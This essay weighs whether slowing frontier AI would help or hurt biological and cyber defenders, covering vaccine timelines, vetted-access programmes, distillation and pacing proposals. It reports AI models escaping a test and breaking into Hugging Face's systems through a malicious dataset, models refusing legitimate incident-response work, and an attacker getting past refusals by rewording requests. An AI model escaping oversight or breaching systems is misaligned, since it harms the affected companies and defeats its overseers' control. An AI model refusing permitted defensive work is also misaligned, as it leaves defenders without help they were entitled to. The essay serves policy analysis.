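Design took up little of the time that the American company Moderna needed to develop its Covid vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and government researchers settled the vaccine's sequence two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the virus's sequence came out.

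| Stage in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the vaccine's sequence, 11 to 13 January | 2 | choosing which part of the virus to copy, and how |
| Preparing for the first volunteer, 13 January to 16 March | 63 | making a first batch, checking it and getting permission |
| Early trials, 16 March to 27 July | 133 | finding a dose and watching for side effects |
| Large trial and review, 27 July to 18 December | 144 | giving two doses, waiting for infections and reviewing the results |

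If a better model had designed the vaccine instantly and halved the time needed to prepare for the first volunteer, the vaccine would have arrived about a month earlier. The other ten months, mostly spent on trials, would still have been needed.

Vaccine trials take time partly because researchers have to wait for infections and side effects to appear. Moderna's large trial had about 30,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. If one in 1,000 unvaccinated people caught the disease each week, it would take six weeks to see 90 infections in the placebo group. If the rate were one in 5,000, it would take 30 weeks. An AI model can help choose trial sites where the disease is spreading, but it can't make the infections happen sooner. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose.

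The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. Removing the first two stages would still leave 277 days of trials and review. To reach the target, researchers would have to do much of the testing in advance, and regulators might have to accept antibody levels as evidence of protection. Regulators already do something similar for the yearly changes to flu vaccines. Both steps depend more on earlier experience with a type of vaccine than on a better AI model.

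Still, a Covid vaccine was unusually easy to design quickly, because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target and how to hold it in a useful shape. For a virus as difficult as HIV, which still has no vaccine, defenders might have no candidate to test, and a frontier model that found one could save years.

Design can also matter for antibody drugs, which can protect someone soon after an injection, without waiting for the body to produce its own antibodies. In November 2020 American regulators authorised one called bamlanivimab against Covid. Five months later they withdrew permission to use it alone, because new variants were resistant to it. An AI system that could quickly redesign the antibody would have been valuable.

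AI can now produce candidate antibodies much faster than older methods. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported that its specialised model Chai-2 had designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. Laboratory tests found at least one that attached to its target for half of the targets. But an antibody that attaches to a virus doesn't always stop it from infecting cells, and a company still has to test each promising antibody in people and make it in large amounts.

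Manufacturing adds a delay that the table leaves out. Moderna could supply its vaccine once it was authorised, but there weren't yet enough doses for everyone. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, around four in ten people in the world had not received any Covid vaccine. Factory capacity, supplies, money and public willingness all limited the pace of vaccination. AI might help defenders run factories more efficiently, but they would still have to build them first.

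### Masks, filters and light

Some protections work even when no one knows which pathogen is spreading. A well-fitting N95 mask removes at least 95% of fine test particles from the air that passes through it. Filters can remove infectious particles from indoor air, and certain kinds of ultraviolet light can kill germs in it.

None of this requires AI, and an attacker can't get around it by giving an airborne virus an unfamiliar genetic sequence. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevented 70% of infections would reduce that number to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. No single measure is likely to achieve this everywhere, but each one reduces how many infections the others need to prevent.

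Somebody has to buy, store and distribute the masks, and people have to wear them properly. Installing filters and ultraviolet lights takes electricians and money. Researchers also need more evidence on how well the lights work in ordinary buildings and how to use them safely. A frontier model might help plan a stockpile or simulate the airflow in a school, but a government could begin buying masks without one. Masks, filters and lights would do much less against a disease that spreads through food or insects.

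### The case for growing defence with AI

The company Red Queen Bio makes the most direct argument for giving biological defenders frontier AI. OpenAI led its first funding round, worth $15 million, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). The company expects biological risk to grow as quickly as AI improves, while government budgets for defence grow slowly if at all. It therefore wants defence to use the same models, automated laboratories and private investment that drive AI forward, an approach it calls "defensive co-scaling".

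Red Queen Bio plans to work with frontier developers to predict what threats their models might make possible, then prepare drugs and vaccines before an attack. It doubts that developers can create purely defensive tools first, because those tools depend on general advances in AI. If the company is right, holding back the strongest models could slow some defensive work.

The plan also answers much of the objection about trials, because a company that tests a vaccine years before an outbreak doesn't have to spend those 277 days during the emergency. Defenders can't prepare for every possible virus, so a model that predicts which ones attackers could soon make would help them choose. It might also find treatments that work against a whole family of viruses.

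OpenAI makes a similar case for its own products in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which offers GPT-Rosalind, a frontier model for the life sciences, to defenders the company has vetted. One partner is building better screening for DNA orders. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether the model can help identify promising drugs and vaccines, and CEPI is getting access for its 100-day project. The announcement describes plans more than results, so it doesn't show how much better the partners do with this model than with an open one.

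Governments have started to accept the idea too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on new medicines and vaccines as well as preventing misuse.

But a lead of a few months is short compared with the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Suppose a frontier model reveals a new threat seven months before open-weight models make it practical. Defenders who started that day and worked at Moderna's pace would be only about two weeks into their large trial after seven months. With a four-month lead, they would still be in early trials. To have a vaccine ready in time, they would need to test and manufacture much faster, or begin before the frontier model came out.

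Red Queen Bio's argument also doesn't show that slowing AI would leave defenders worse off overall. If the danger grows with AI, slower progress should eventually slow the danger. Defenders might lose some warning of what open models would make possible next, but they would have more time to finish trials on vaccines they had already designed.

Money may be a more immediate limit than AI. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* raises the question of who will pay companies to prepare for attacks that may never happen. Three start-ups it discusses, Red Queen Bio, Valthos and Aclid, had raised a combined $49 million, about an eighth of the low estimate for running the Threat Net hospital network for a year. According to the article, the American budget proposal for 2026 would cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs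 against such threats.

Red Queen Bio wants to borrow ideas from catastrophe insurance, since AI investors have a lot to lose from a pandemic. It is uncertain whether they will pay enough. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange supports using AI to speed up defence but complains that nobody has properly worked out what this would involve. Critics have pressed Red Queen Bio to explain how it would keep its own research into threats from becoming dangerous.

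### Specialised biological models

Many of the biological advances that supporters of frontier AI hope for may come from smaller models trained on biological data. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models called Evo to compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of the designs worked. According to the article, a relatively light model trained on good biological data can do such work, while general AI usually improves with huge amounts of data and computing.

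Chai-2 and Radical Numerics' pathogen detector are also specialised models. A limit on training the largest general models would not necessarily stop anyone from building or improving tools like these. A university without access to GPT-Rosalind might make more progress with good laboratory data and a smaller model.

Specialised models can also help attackers. Guerra told Axios that openly available biological tools and data worry her more than those that drug companies keep private. Limits on general models alone would leave this danger in place.

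General and specialised models also work together. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software. A better general model could therefore let a small vaccine team, or an attacker, use tools that now require an expert. The results don't establish what the agents can design, and Lee and colleagues call for more testing of this.

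### No update for the human body

Vaccinating people is harder than updating the software on their computers. Each dose has to reach a person who agrees to take it, and the body needs time to respond. Protection may be partial or fade, and the pathogen may change.

Finding weaknesses first helps defenders less in biology than in software. If Mythos finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can fix it before attackers have a model that could find it. If a frontier model finds a way to make people sick, defenders may have no remedy, and they have to keep the finding secret. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information that helps create a biological weapon also helps create a vaccine. But an attacker may be able to use that information much sooner than defenders can.

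Biological attackers face obstacles that hackers don't. A hacker can copy a working exploit and try it on thousands of computers in minutes, while someone making a pathogen has to work with living material and may fail at any step. Defenders can take advantage of this through screening and by controlling dangerous materials. But if the pathogen spreads from person to person, the attacker may need to succeed only once.

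Cleaner indoor air is probably the closest thing biology has to rewriting software in a safer language. A building's owner can install filters years before an attack, and the filters protect everyone inside, including people who can't or won't be vaccinated, from many different airborne diseases. Nobody needs to know in advance which disease a future model might help someone make.

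## Can defenders use the frontier models that already exist?

Masks and air filters would work just as well if AI stopped improving. Defenders who rely on frontier models have more to lose from restraint, but only if they can get those models and safeguards don't block their work. For most of 2026, few defenders had access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model, and safeguards often blocked security work on the models anyone could buy. Since October, most people who work in security have at least been able to apply for better access.

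### Who can get the strongest models

Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, launched Project Glasswing with Anthropic on 7 April. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to them and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote ten million would cost $3,750, or $195,000 a year if run weekly.

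Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

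For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in 1,000 of them by June.

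Anthropic widened access again in August. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that defenders could now use Mythos 5's security skills through partner companies' products, and Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to the same report. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos to a programme that vets security workers and switches off some safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has had two levels since August.

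| Level of access | Who can apply | Work it covers | Models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | organisations and individuals | responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | authorised test attacks, building exploits | the same |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | the same |
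| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | organisations and individuals | responding to break-ins, analysing malware, reviewing code | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | authorised test attacks, building exploits | GPT-6.2 Astra and others; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

An independent researcher with a paid Claude subscription can therefore apply for Mythos. Anthropic checks the applicant's identity and aims to decide within two days. Organisations must also use multi-factor authentication and replace their software's keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must show that it has existed for a year and employs at least two certified testers. Anthropic aims to review those applications in two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. It reviews Specialized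 Access applications with the US government and is moving Glasswing's members to that level.

OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Anyone with a suitable account can use Astra, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. Individuals can't apply for Red.

The difference between Blue and Red access can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models answered test requests for help with tasks such as chaining exploits and getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for Red users, answered 95.0%. OpenAI chose risky requests for this test, so the figures don't show how often the models refuse ordinary defensive work.

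Red access gave users broader permissions more than it gave them a more capable model. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark. But Sol did best on ExploitBench under the standard limits, and it wrote better reports on the flaws it found.

Both companies restrict what a security firm can do for its customers, which matters to schools and clinics without security staff. Anthropic lets an approved firm's employees use Claude on a customer's behalf. It also accepts applications for defensive products in which the customer can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own requests. OpenAI doesn't allow firms to build Daybreak access into products for customers, and refers them to a separate partner programme.

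In biology, OpenAI vets the defenders who use GPT-Rosalind, while Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers only security work.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, safeguards blocked defenders during an emergency at Hugging Face. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models got in through a malicious dataset, which made one of the company's machines run their code. They collected login credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed them with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts.

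The investigators then needed AI to reconstruct what the intruders had done, find out which credentials they had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Switching to GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines avoided the refusals and kept the attack data and exposed credentials inside the company.

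The obstacle was permission to use the closed models. They probably had the necessary skill, since Opus 4.8 did much better than GLM-5.2 in Kassianik and colleagues' test of log investigation. OpenAI already had an access programme for defenders, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access now cover this kind of investigation, but a two-day review is too slow for work that has to be done in hours, so a company needs approval before an attack.

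Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further and called for all defenders to get "more powerful models without restrictions", as CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports. In the same article, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, argued for controlled access for different users instead of removing the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved toward controlled access.

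According to Hugging Face, GLM-5.2 analysed the log. The company removed the intruders by closing the hole they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials. The case therefore doesn't show that an open-weight model can stop a frontier one, although Williamson wrote for CEPA that GLM-5.2 "succeeded in defusing the danger" and concluded that AI defence matches AI offence. An unrestricted Fable might have found things that GLM-5.2 missed, but nobody ran it on the same log. Hugging Face also had powerful machines and staff who knew how to run large models. A hospital would probably have struggled to do the same.

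### The suspension of Fable 5

Approved defenders can also suddenly lose access to a closed model. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a complete shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, and they stayed off for several weeks.

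The immediate loss to cybersecurity was probably small. Fable 5 passed security questions to an older model anyway, according to CNA, and that model stayed available. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5 and was still deciding who would get it. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing's members should still have had Mythos Preview.

The suspension showed defenders the risk of relying on one company's model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationalities. Such checks could be awkward for a security team with members in several countries. Baloo told Help Net Security that security chiefs should plan for their dependence on a handful of AI providers. A team can protect itself by keeping an open-weight model as a backup, since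 no government order can remove it from the team's machines.

A limit on training stronger models, by contrast, would have left Fable 5 and Mythos 5 running.

### How many defenders use the newest models?

Many organisations don't use the newest models even when nothing prevents them. Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of the AI company Savvi AI, says that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes her and reports a finding by the finance company Ramp that the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI developers' revenue from companies.

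This is weak evidence about defenders. Mikhailov gives no figures, and Ramp's finding is about how much businesses spend. A small company could use the newest model for a few important jobs and hardly appear in Ramp's figures. Neither source separates security teams from the rest of a business, and those teams may adopt new models sooner because they know what attackers can do.

Slow purchasing may keep defenders from using the lead that frontier models have over open-weight ones. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects deepfakes, told PYMNTS that new AI capabilities are used in fraud against bank call centres three to six months after their release. He said defenders can move only as fast as their organisations' purchasing allows. If a bank takes a year to approve a new frontier model, an open-weight model will probably have caught up with it before the bank starts using it. Holding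 back the next frontier model would do that bank little harm in the first year.

### Giving defenders a head start

Almost a year before Glasswing, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed giving defenders early access to frontier AI. Its May 2025 report, which coined the term "differential access", proposed small coalitions of AI developers and organisations whose software many others use. IAPS named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples, and all three became Glasswing partners.

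Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricting access with a pandemic lockdown, which gains time to develop and distribute a vaccine. They want governments and companies to promote defensive AI while they restrict access.

The first step would be to choose which organisations to prioritise. One approach is to equip cloud providers and security companies, because each serves many customers. Another is to start where an attack would do the most harm, such as power and water. Governments would then pay to adapt the models into tools for those organisations. For example, engineers could test a tool on a copy of a water plant's control system before using it on the real one. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending over $40 million on a similar effort for hospitals. For organisations that can't install such tools themselves, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside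 their staff.

In another 2026 IAPS proposal, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt ask the US government to play a larger role. They criticise Glasswing and Trusted Access for concentrating on finding flaws when many infrastructure operators can't fix the flaws they already have. A hospital or power company may have to keep its systems running all day, so it needs help deciding which updates can wait and how to protect a system in the meantime.

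They also object to relying on expensive models. They say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so the $3,750 scan might cost $150 with a smaller one. They want the government to negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the strongest ones, and to use AI to scan software it wrote or commissioned for its own use. The government is mainly responsible for that software, so companies and volunteers can't be expected to fix it.

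The complaint that infrastructure operators were missing from the programmes has become less serious since June, when Anthropic began admitting power and water companies. The complaints about cost and repairs still stand. Much of what IAPS proposes, including the engineers and test systems, would help defenders even after open-weight models caught up with theirs.

### Who loses more from restricted access?

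Critics of restricted access argue that it hurts defenders more than attackers. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers and can check software before releasing it. He says skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they want with older methods, so defenders may have more to gain from AI. Baloo adds that defenders are always short of time, people and tools, while attackers rarely worry about budgets or purchasing rules. The same obstacle therefore delays defenders more. She advises security chiefs to "plan for capability parity rather than capability exclusivity". Her employer, Aisle, would benefit from wider access to models.

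Supporters reply that a new capability does the most damage if attackers get it before defenders have prepared. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the early previews as a chance to strengthen defences. It warns that trusted access helps only if defenders also decide quickly what to fix and then fix it.

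The two sides often treat limited release and refusals as one policy, but their records since April are very different.

*Limited release gave some defenders a head start.* Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for about 143 days before GLM-5.3, which came close to it on some tests, became available for download around 28 August. As of its September report on misuse, Anthropic had detected no hacking with Mythos. Members' fixes also protected outsiders, such as everyone who updated Firefox.

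But the head start was short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, but an open-weight model came close to matching it in less than three. The water and power companies given access to Mythos on 2 June had at most 87 days to use it before that happened. Meanwhile, maintainers of open-source software were struggling to fix the flaws Mythos had already found.

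*Refusals have worked less well.* They stopped Hugging Face's investigators, who were legitimately examining their own logs, but did much less to stop the unskilled hacker in Uren's account, who reworded his requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. Baloo's argument fits this evidence well. But this doesn't mean developers should drop refusals for everyone, because some attackers use closed models despite the monitoring, as the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report did.

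The autumn attacks don't settle the dispute, because many victims had left known weaknesses unfixed, and better access to Mythos would not have fixed them by itself. The public models could help with much of the routine work of fixing them under their normal safeguards.

Restricted access is a bigger problem when a defender needs to know what the newest models can do to its systems. If open-weight models match Astra early in 2027, as the lag cited by Haigh implies, organisations with Daybreak Red will by then have had months to test their systems against Astra's capabilities. An independent researcher limited to Daybreak Blue may have to use another company's model or wait for the open-weight one, which attackers will get on the same day.

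## How would different kinds of restraint change the gap between attackers and defenders?

Restraint would shrink or end the lead that defenders get from using frontier models. It would also slow attackers if the developers of open-weight models rely on learning from closed ones. They seem to do so to some extent, so a stop in frontier training would probably delay attackers by some months but not stop them permanently. Organisations that patch slowly or use old models would benefit from that delay, while companies that search their code with the newest models would lose some protection.

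### Counting in months

One simple way to compare the possible outcomes is to measure capability in months of frontier progress, with today's best closed models at 0. If open-weight models lag by four months, which is at the short end of the estimates for hacking, they are now at −4.

If nothing changes, the best closed models will reach 12 in a year and open-weight models will reach 8. Defenders with access to the closed models will be four months ahead of attackers who use the open ones.

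If every frontier developer stops training today, the effect depends on whether open-weight developers can advance without them. If they can only follow, their models reach the frontier's level of 0 in month 4 and stay there. Attackers and defenders are then at parity, and after a year attackers are eight months behind where they would have been. If open-weight developers can keep their old pace, their models still reach 8 after a year. Defenders can download those models too, so they also reach 8, but the pause has removed their lead without setting attackers back.

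The table adds some milder policies. At half speed, developers of closed models take two years to make one year's progress. With a release delay, they train as before but release each new model six months later. The last row adds early access for vetted defenders. Open-weight developers who can only follow closed developers stay four months behind the closed models available to the public.

| Policy | Defenders after a year, if open models only follow | Attackers | Defenders after a year, if open models carry on | Attackers |
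|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Training stops | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Training at half speed | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Release six months later | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Release six months later, early access for vetted defenders | 12 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

If open-weight developers can keep advancing without the closed developers, attackers reach a capability of 8 whatever the closed developers do, and restraint makes most defenders lose their lead without holding attackers back. If open-weight developers can only follow the closed ones, every policy in the table leaves attackers four to eight months behind where they would otherwise be. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the model treats capability as a single quantity and leaves out private AI models and differences in computing power.

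### Which defences need the lead?

Suppose a model must reach level 6 to find a certain flaw in a web browser. Without restraint, the browser's maker can find the flaw in month 6 and attackers can find it in month 10, so the maker has four months to fix it and update users' browsers. If frontier developers stop training before level 6 and open-weight models only catch up to theirs, neither side finds the flaw. If open-weight developers keep improving their models, both sides have a level 6 model in month 10 and the maker has no head start.

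Slower progress doesn't necessarily leave the maker less time to fix the flaw. At half speed, closed models reach level 6 in month 12. If open models still follow four months later, attackers reach it in month 16. The maker's lead in capability has halved, but the maker still has four months.

For other defences, the attacker's level matters more than the defender's lead. Suppose attackers with today's open-weight models need 16 days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and every four months of progress halves that time. Customers take seven days to install the fix. At level 0, attackers need eight days, so their exploit is ready a day after customers have installed the fix. At level 8, they need two days, so customers are exposed for five days. These times don't depend on the defender's model, so these customers are safer if attackers stay at level 0 than if their supplier has a four-month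 lead.

A stop wouldn't take away the models attackers already have, though. GLM-5.3 can build exploits for Firefox before the fixes reach users. A stop would keep attackers from doing the same to harder targets, but Firefox would still need faster updates.

Biology is closer to the second example. A four-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to test a vaccine, so defenders would gain more from a delay in attackers' capabilities, provided they used the extra time to finish vaccines or install air filters.

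Restraint does the least harm to organisations that adopt AI slowly. A hospital that takes a year to approve a model will be using today's frontier model, at level 0, a year from now. Without restraint, attackers will be eight months ahead of it. If frontier training stops and open models catch up but go no further, the hospital and its attackers will have equally capable models. If open models keep improving beyond that point, attackers will be eight months ahead, as they would be without restraint.

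David Bianco of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, expects an AI slowdown to have little effect on cybersecurity. *Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”* (Bianco, 2026) argues that models have improved faster than defenders have learned to use them, so better harnesses for existing models may help more than new models. Bianco also points out that many organisations still neglect basics such as keeping a list of their machines, limiting what each account can do and dividing the network so that an intruder can't reach all of it.

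The attacks of autumn 2026 support his point about the basics, but his claim that new models bring only incremental gains in security is harder to reconcile with the tests. In Semgrep's August comparison, Claude Opus 5 found about four times as many flaws as Opus 4.8. A slowdown would therefore hurt a company like Mozilla somewhat, even if most organisations hardly noticed.

### Can open-weight developers carry on alone?

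The strongest reason to think they can't is *distillation*. A developer sends many questions and tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and uses its answers to train another model, the student. Learning from examples of good work takes much less computing power than learning by trial and error.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In a post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*, he says Moonshot built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China denies its developers have used distillation unfairly.

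Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them match or surpass it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. If he is right, open-weight developers who depend on distillation will stay behind the frontier. He has a commercial interest here, because Anthropic sells the models that it says others are copying.

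Chinese developers' limited computing power is another reason to think that they get help. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts their best models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. The article argues that Chinese companies are talented and inventive but could not keep up without American help.

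AI companies that are behind can distill the leaders' closed models, use methods that American companies have already proved, train on the same practice tasks or steal secrets. ChinaTalk prefers to call all of this "drafting". It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, which therefore shortens the lag by about seven months.

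Open-weight models' hacking ability may depend less on distillation than their other skills do. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits because Anthropic's safeguards block dangerous hacking requests, which leaves few answers to distill. If so, an open-weight developer has to find another way to teach its model to attack.

Z.ai seems to have found a way to make a model better at exploiting security flaws without training a new base model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base model, but GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% about two months later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai had the model attempt tasks such as finding security flaws in simulated workspaces, and rewarded it when it succeeded. AI agents built some of the workspaces, and a separate agent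 scored the attempts. Z.ai used a scorer only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

Hacking suits this kind of practice because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so the model doesn't need a teacher to show it a good answer. GLM-5.3's improvement is therefore the best evidence that halting frontier training would not stop open-weight models from getting better at hacking.

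But it doesn't prove that Z.ai worked alone. The company hasn't disclosed GLM-5.3's training data, and the shared base model may have been trained on material distilled from closed models. GLM-5.3 also remained well behind Mythos 5 on the same test. The case shows that an open-weight developer can catch up quickly through practice, but not that it can set a new record without following another developer. No one knows how much further Z.ai could improve the model without training a new base.

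The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases. Suppose following closed models has put open-weight developers seven months ahead of where they would be if they had always worked alone, at −4 instead of −11. After a stop, they could still follow closed models up to 0 by month 4. They would stay there until month 11, when their own research, if it advanced at the old pace, would reach the same point and begin to take them past it. After two years, attackers and defenders would both be at 13. Without the stop, attackers would have reached 20 and defenders 24.

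On these assumptions, a stop would delay attackers by seven months and leave defenders at parity with them. But ChinaTalk's estimate is for AI in general. The delay could be shorter for hacking, because models learn it so well through practice. It could be longer if Chinese developers lacked the chips to keep up their old pace on their own.

*America First*, an article by mtslive, suggests measuring how much each new model from outside the United States depends on American models. If most depended on them heavily, the United States could slow progress almost everywhere by slowing its own companies, without a treaty. The article describes this as speculation and notes that American companies have also adopted techniques that Chinese developers invented.

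### What the pacing proposals would do

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text.

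The letter's signatories want the option of more time partly to "develop security measures", but they don't mention open-weight models or the risk that attackers would catch up. The letter alone wouldn't change the positions in the table. A later agreement could have very different effects depending on whether it covered open-weight developers. OpenAI, which endorsed the letter, said it hoped to work on the necessary tools with other companies and "the open-source community".

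Amodei goes further in his September essay. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with China. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to make their models safer.

Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* points out that Amodei's essay contains no timetable, limit on computing power or common measure of progress. Without these, nobody can calculate the exact effect of his proposal. It is closer to half speed than to a stop, because Amodei doesn't want to halt training. In his November essay, he adds "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

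He addresses open-weight models indirectly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants limits on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures would make it harder for Chinese developers to carry on alone or to follow others. If the measures ended all following, and following is worth seven months, attackers would eventually fall to 11 months behind the frontier. The real effect would be smaller, because nobody can stop competitors from reading research papers or learning from what others have shown to be possible.

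The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. It describes a mathematical study, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two rivals. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the rival uses the pause to catch up. In the study, this situation ends when the rival fears catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, other critics think withholding American chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow.

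ChinaTalk is more optimistic about acting without China. It expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a year of progress takes ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computers would fall behind by 12 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.6 months. That is around half of the general lead of six to seven months, but most of a four-month lead in hacking.

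ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve or even increase the lead, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But ordinary defenders would have to wait too, so only the developers and anyone they allowed to use the unreleased models would have the lead.

A limit on AI progress could also miss gains in hacking ability, depending on how progress is measured. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed measuring it by a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A model that predicts text better has lower perplexity. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so this measure would show no progress between them, although the exploit score more than doubled. A limit based on pretraining alone could slow frontier models in general while leaving developers free to make both closed and open models much better at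 attacking.

If only one company slowed down, the gap would change very little, because defenders could buy the best model from a competitor. In August OpenAI slowed development of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also quotes a warning in Anthropic's policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weak safeguards continued.

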